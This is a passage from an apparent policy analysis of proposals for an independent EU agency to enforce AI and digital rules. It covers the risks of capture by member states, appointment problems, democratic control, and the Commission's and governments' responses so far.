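Bruegel sees an advantage in this distance, because independent agencies can act as "lightning rods" for unpopular decisions. A prime minister who receives an angry call about a fine can truthfully say that the agency decided. This answer probably works for most fines, but it would be much less convincing after a decision to remove a major American model from the market. Governments might then threaten the agency's budget or try to change its founding law. An agency would be safer if fees covered most of its costs, but legislators could still reduce its powers.

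#### Capture by member states

Removing the commissioners' influence could give national governments more influence. A board of national regulators decides ESMA's fines, and CERRE proposes giving such regulators a part in important decisions. They would have to act in a personal capacity, but a regulator from a country with a large AI company might still hesitate to vote for a heavy fine against it.

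The danger that governments will influence an EU agency through national officials on its board is greater for AI than for platforms, because most national AI authorities need not be completely independent. In Italy, for example, the prime minister can remove officials who might sit on the board, so the government could influence their votes even if the agency's statute required independence. AMLA's model of full-time board members is therefore a better choice for AI than ESMA's, in which national officials vote.

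Appointments could also be a problem. Zenner and Koomen recall that Romania opposed its own citizen's candidacy for European chief prosecutor, and that Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner. Parliament's scrutiny of candidates would help, but under their proposal the Council, which represents national governments, would make the final choice.

#### Democratic control

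CERRE accepts that enforcement always involves some policy choices and does not want an agency to make the major ones. It suggests protecting individual cases from politicians while giving politicians a legitimate way to communicate their priorities. The Commission could, for example, publicly ask an AI agency to concentrate on cyberattacks for a year, but it could not telephone the agency about a particular company. This seems workable, and German data protection authorities had to work with less guidance after 2010.

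### How the Commission and governments have responded

The Commission does not appear to have publicly answered Zenner and Koomen's plan. Bertuzzi reports in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that Brussels and national governments have been reluctant to give up powers, and that the governments do not want to pay for an expensive new body. But governments are not united. Ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025, according to Bruegel.

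In July 2026 the Commission told Parliament that it would continue to enforce the DSA "rigorously, fairly, and with full transparency". It made this promise in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026), which replied to a broader resolution, not to the agency proposals. On 4 December the Commission opened an evaluation of the DSA that it aims to finish by November 2027. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists the law's scope and complaint procedures among the topics, but not who should enforce it.

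In a 2022 speech that CERRE quotes, Didier Reynders, then justice commissioner, said that the Commission could not enforce data protection law in the way it enforces the DSA and DMA, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority. Reynders was opposing central enforcement of data protection, not defending an AI agency. But his remark implies that the Commission is not independent enough to enforce data protection law, and because the AI Office is part of the Commission, this lends some support to the Office's critics. The Commission will also write the 2029 assessment of whether an agency is needed, although an agency would take away some of its powers.
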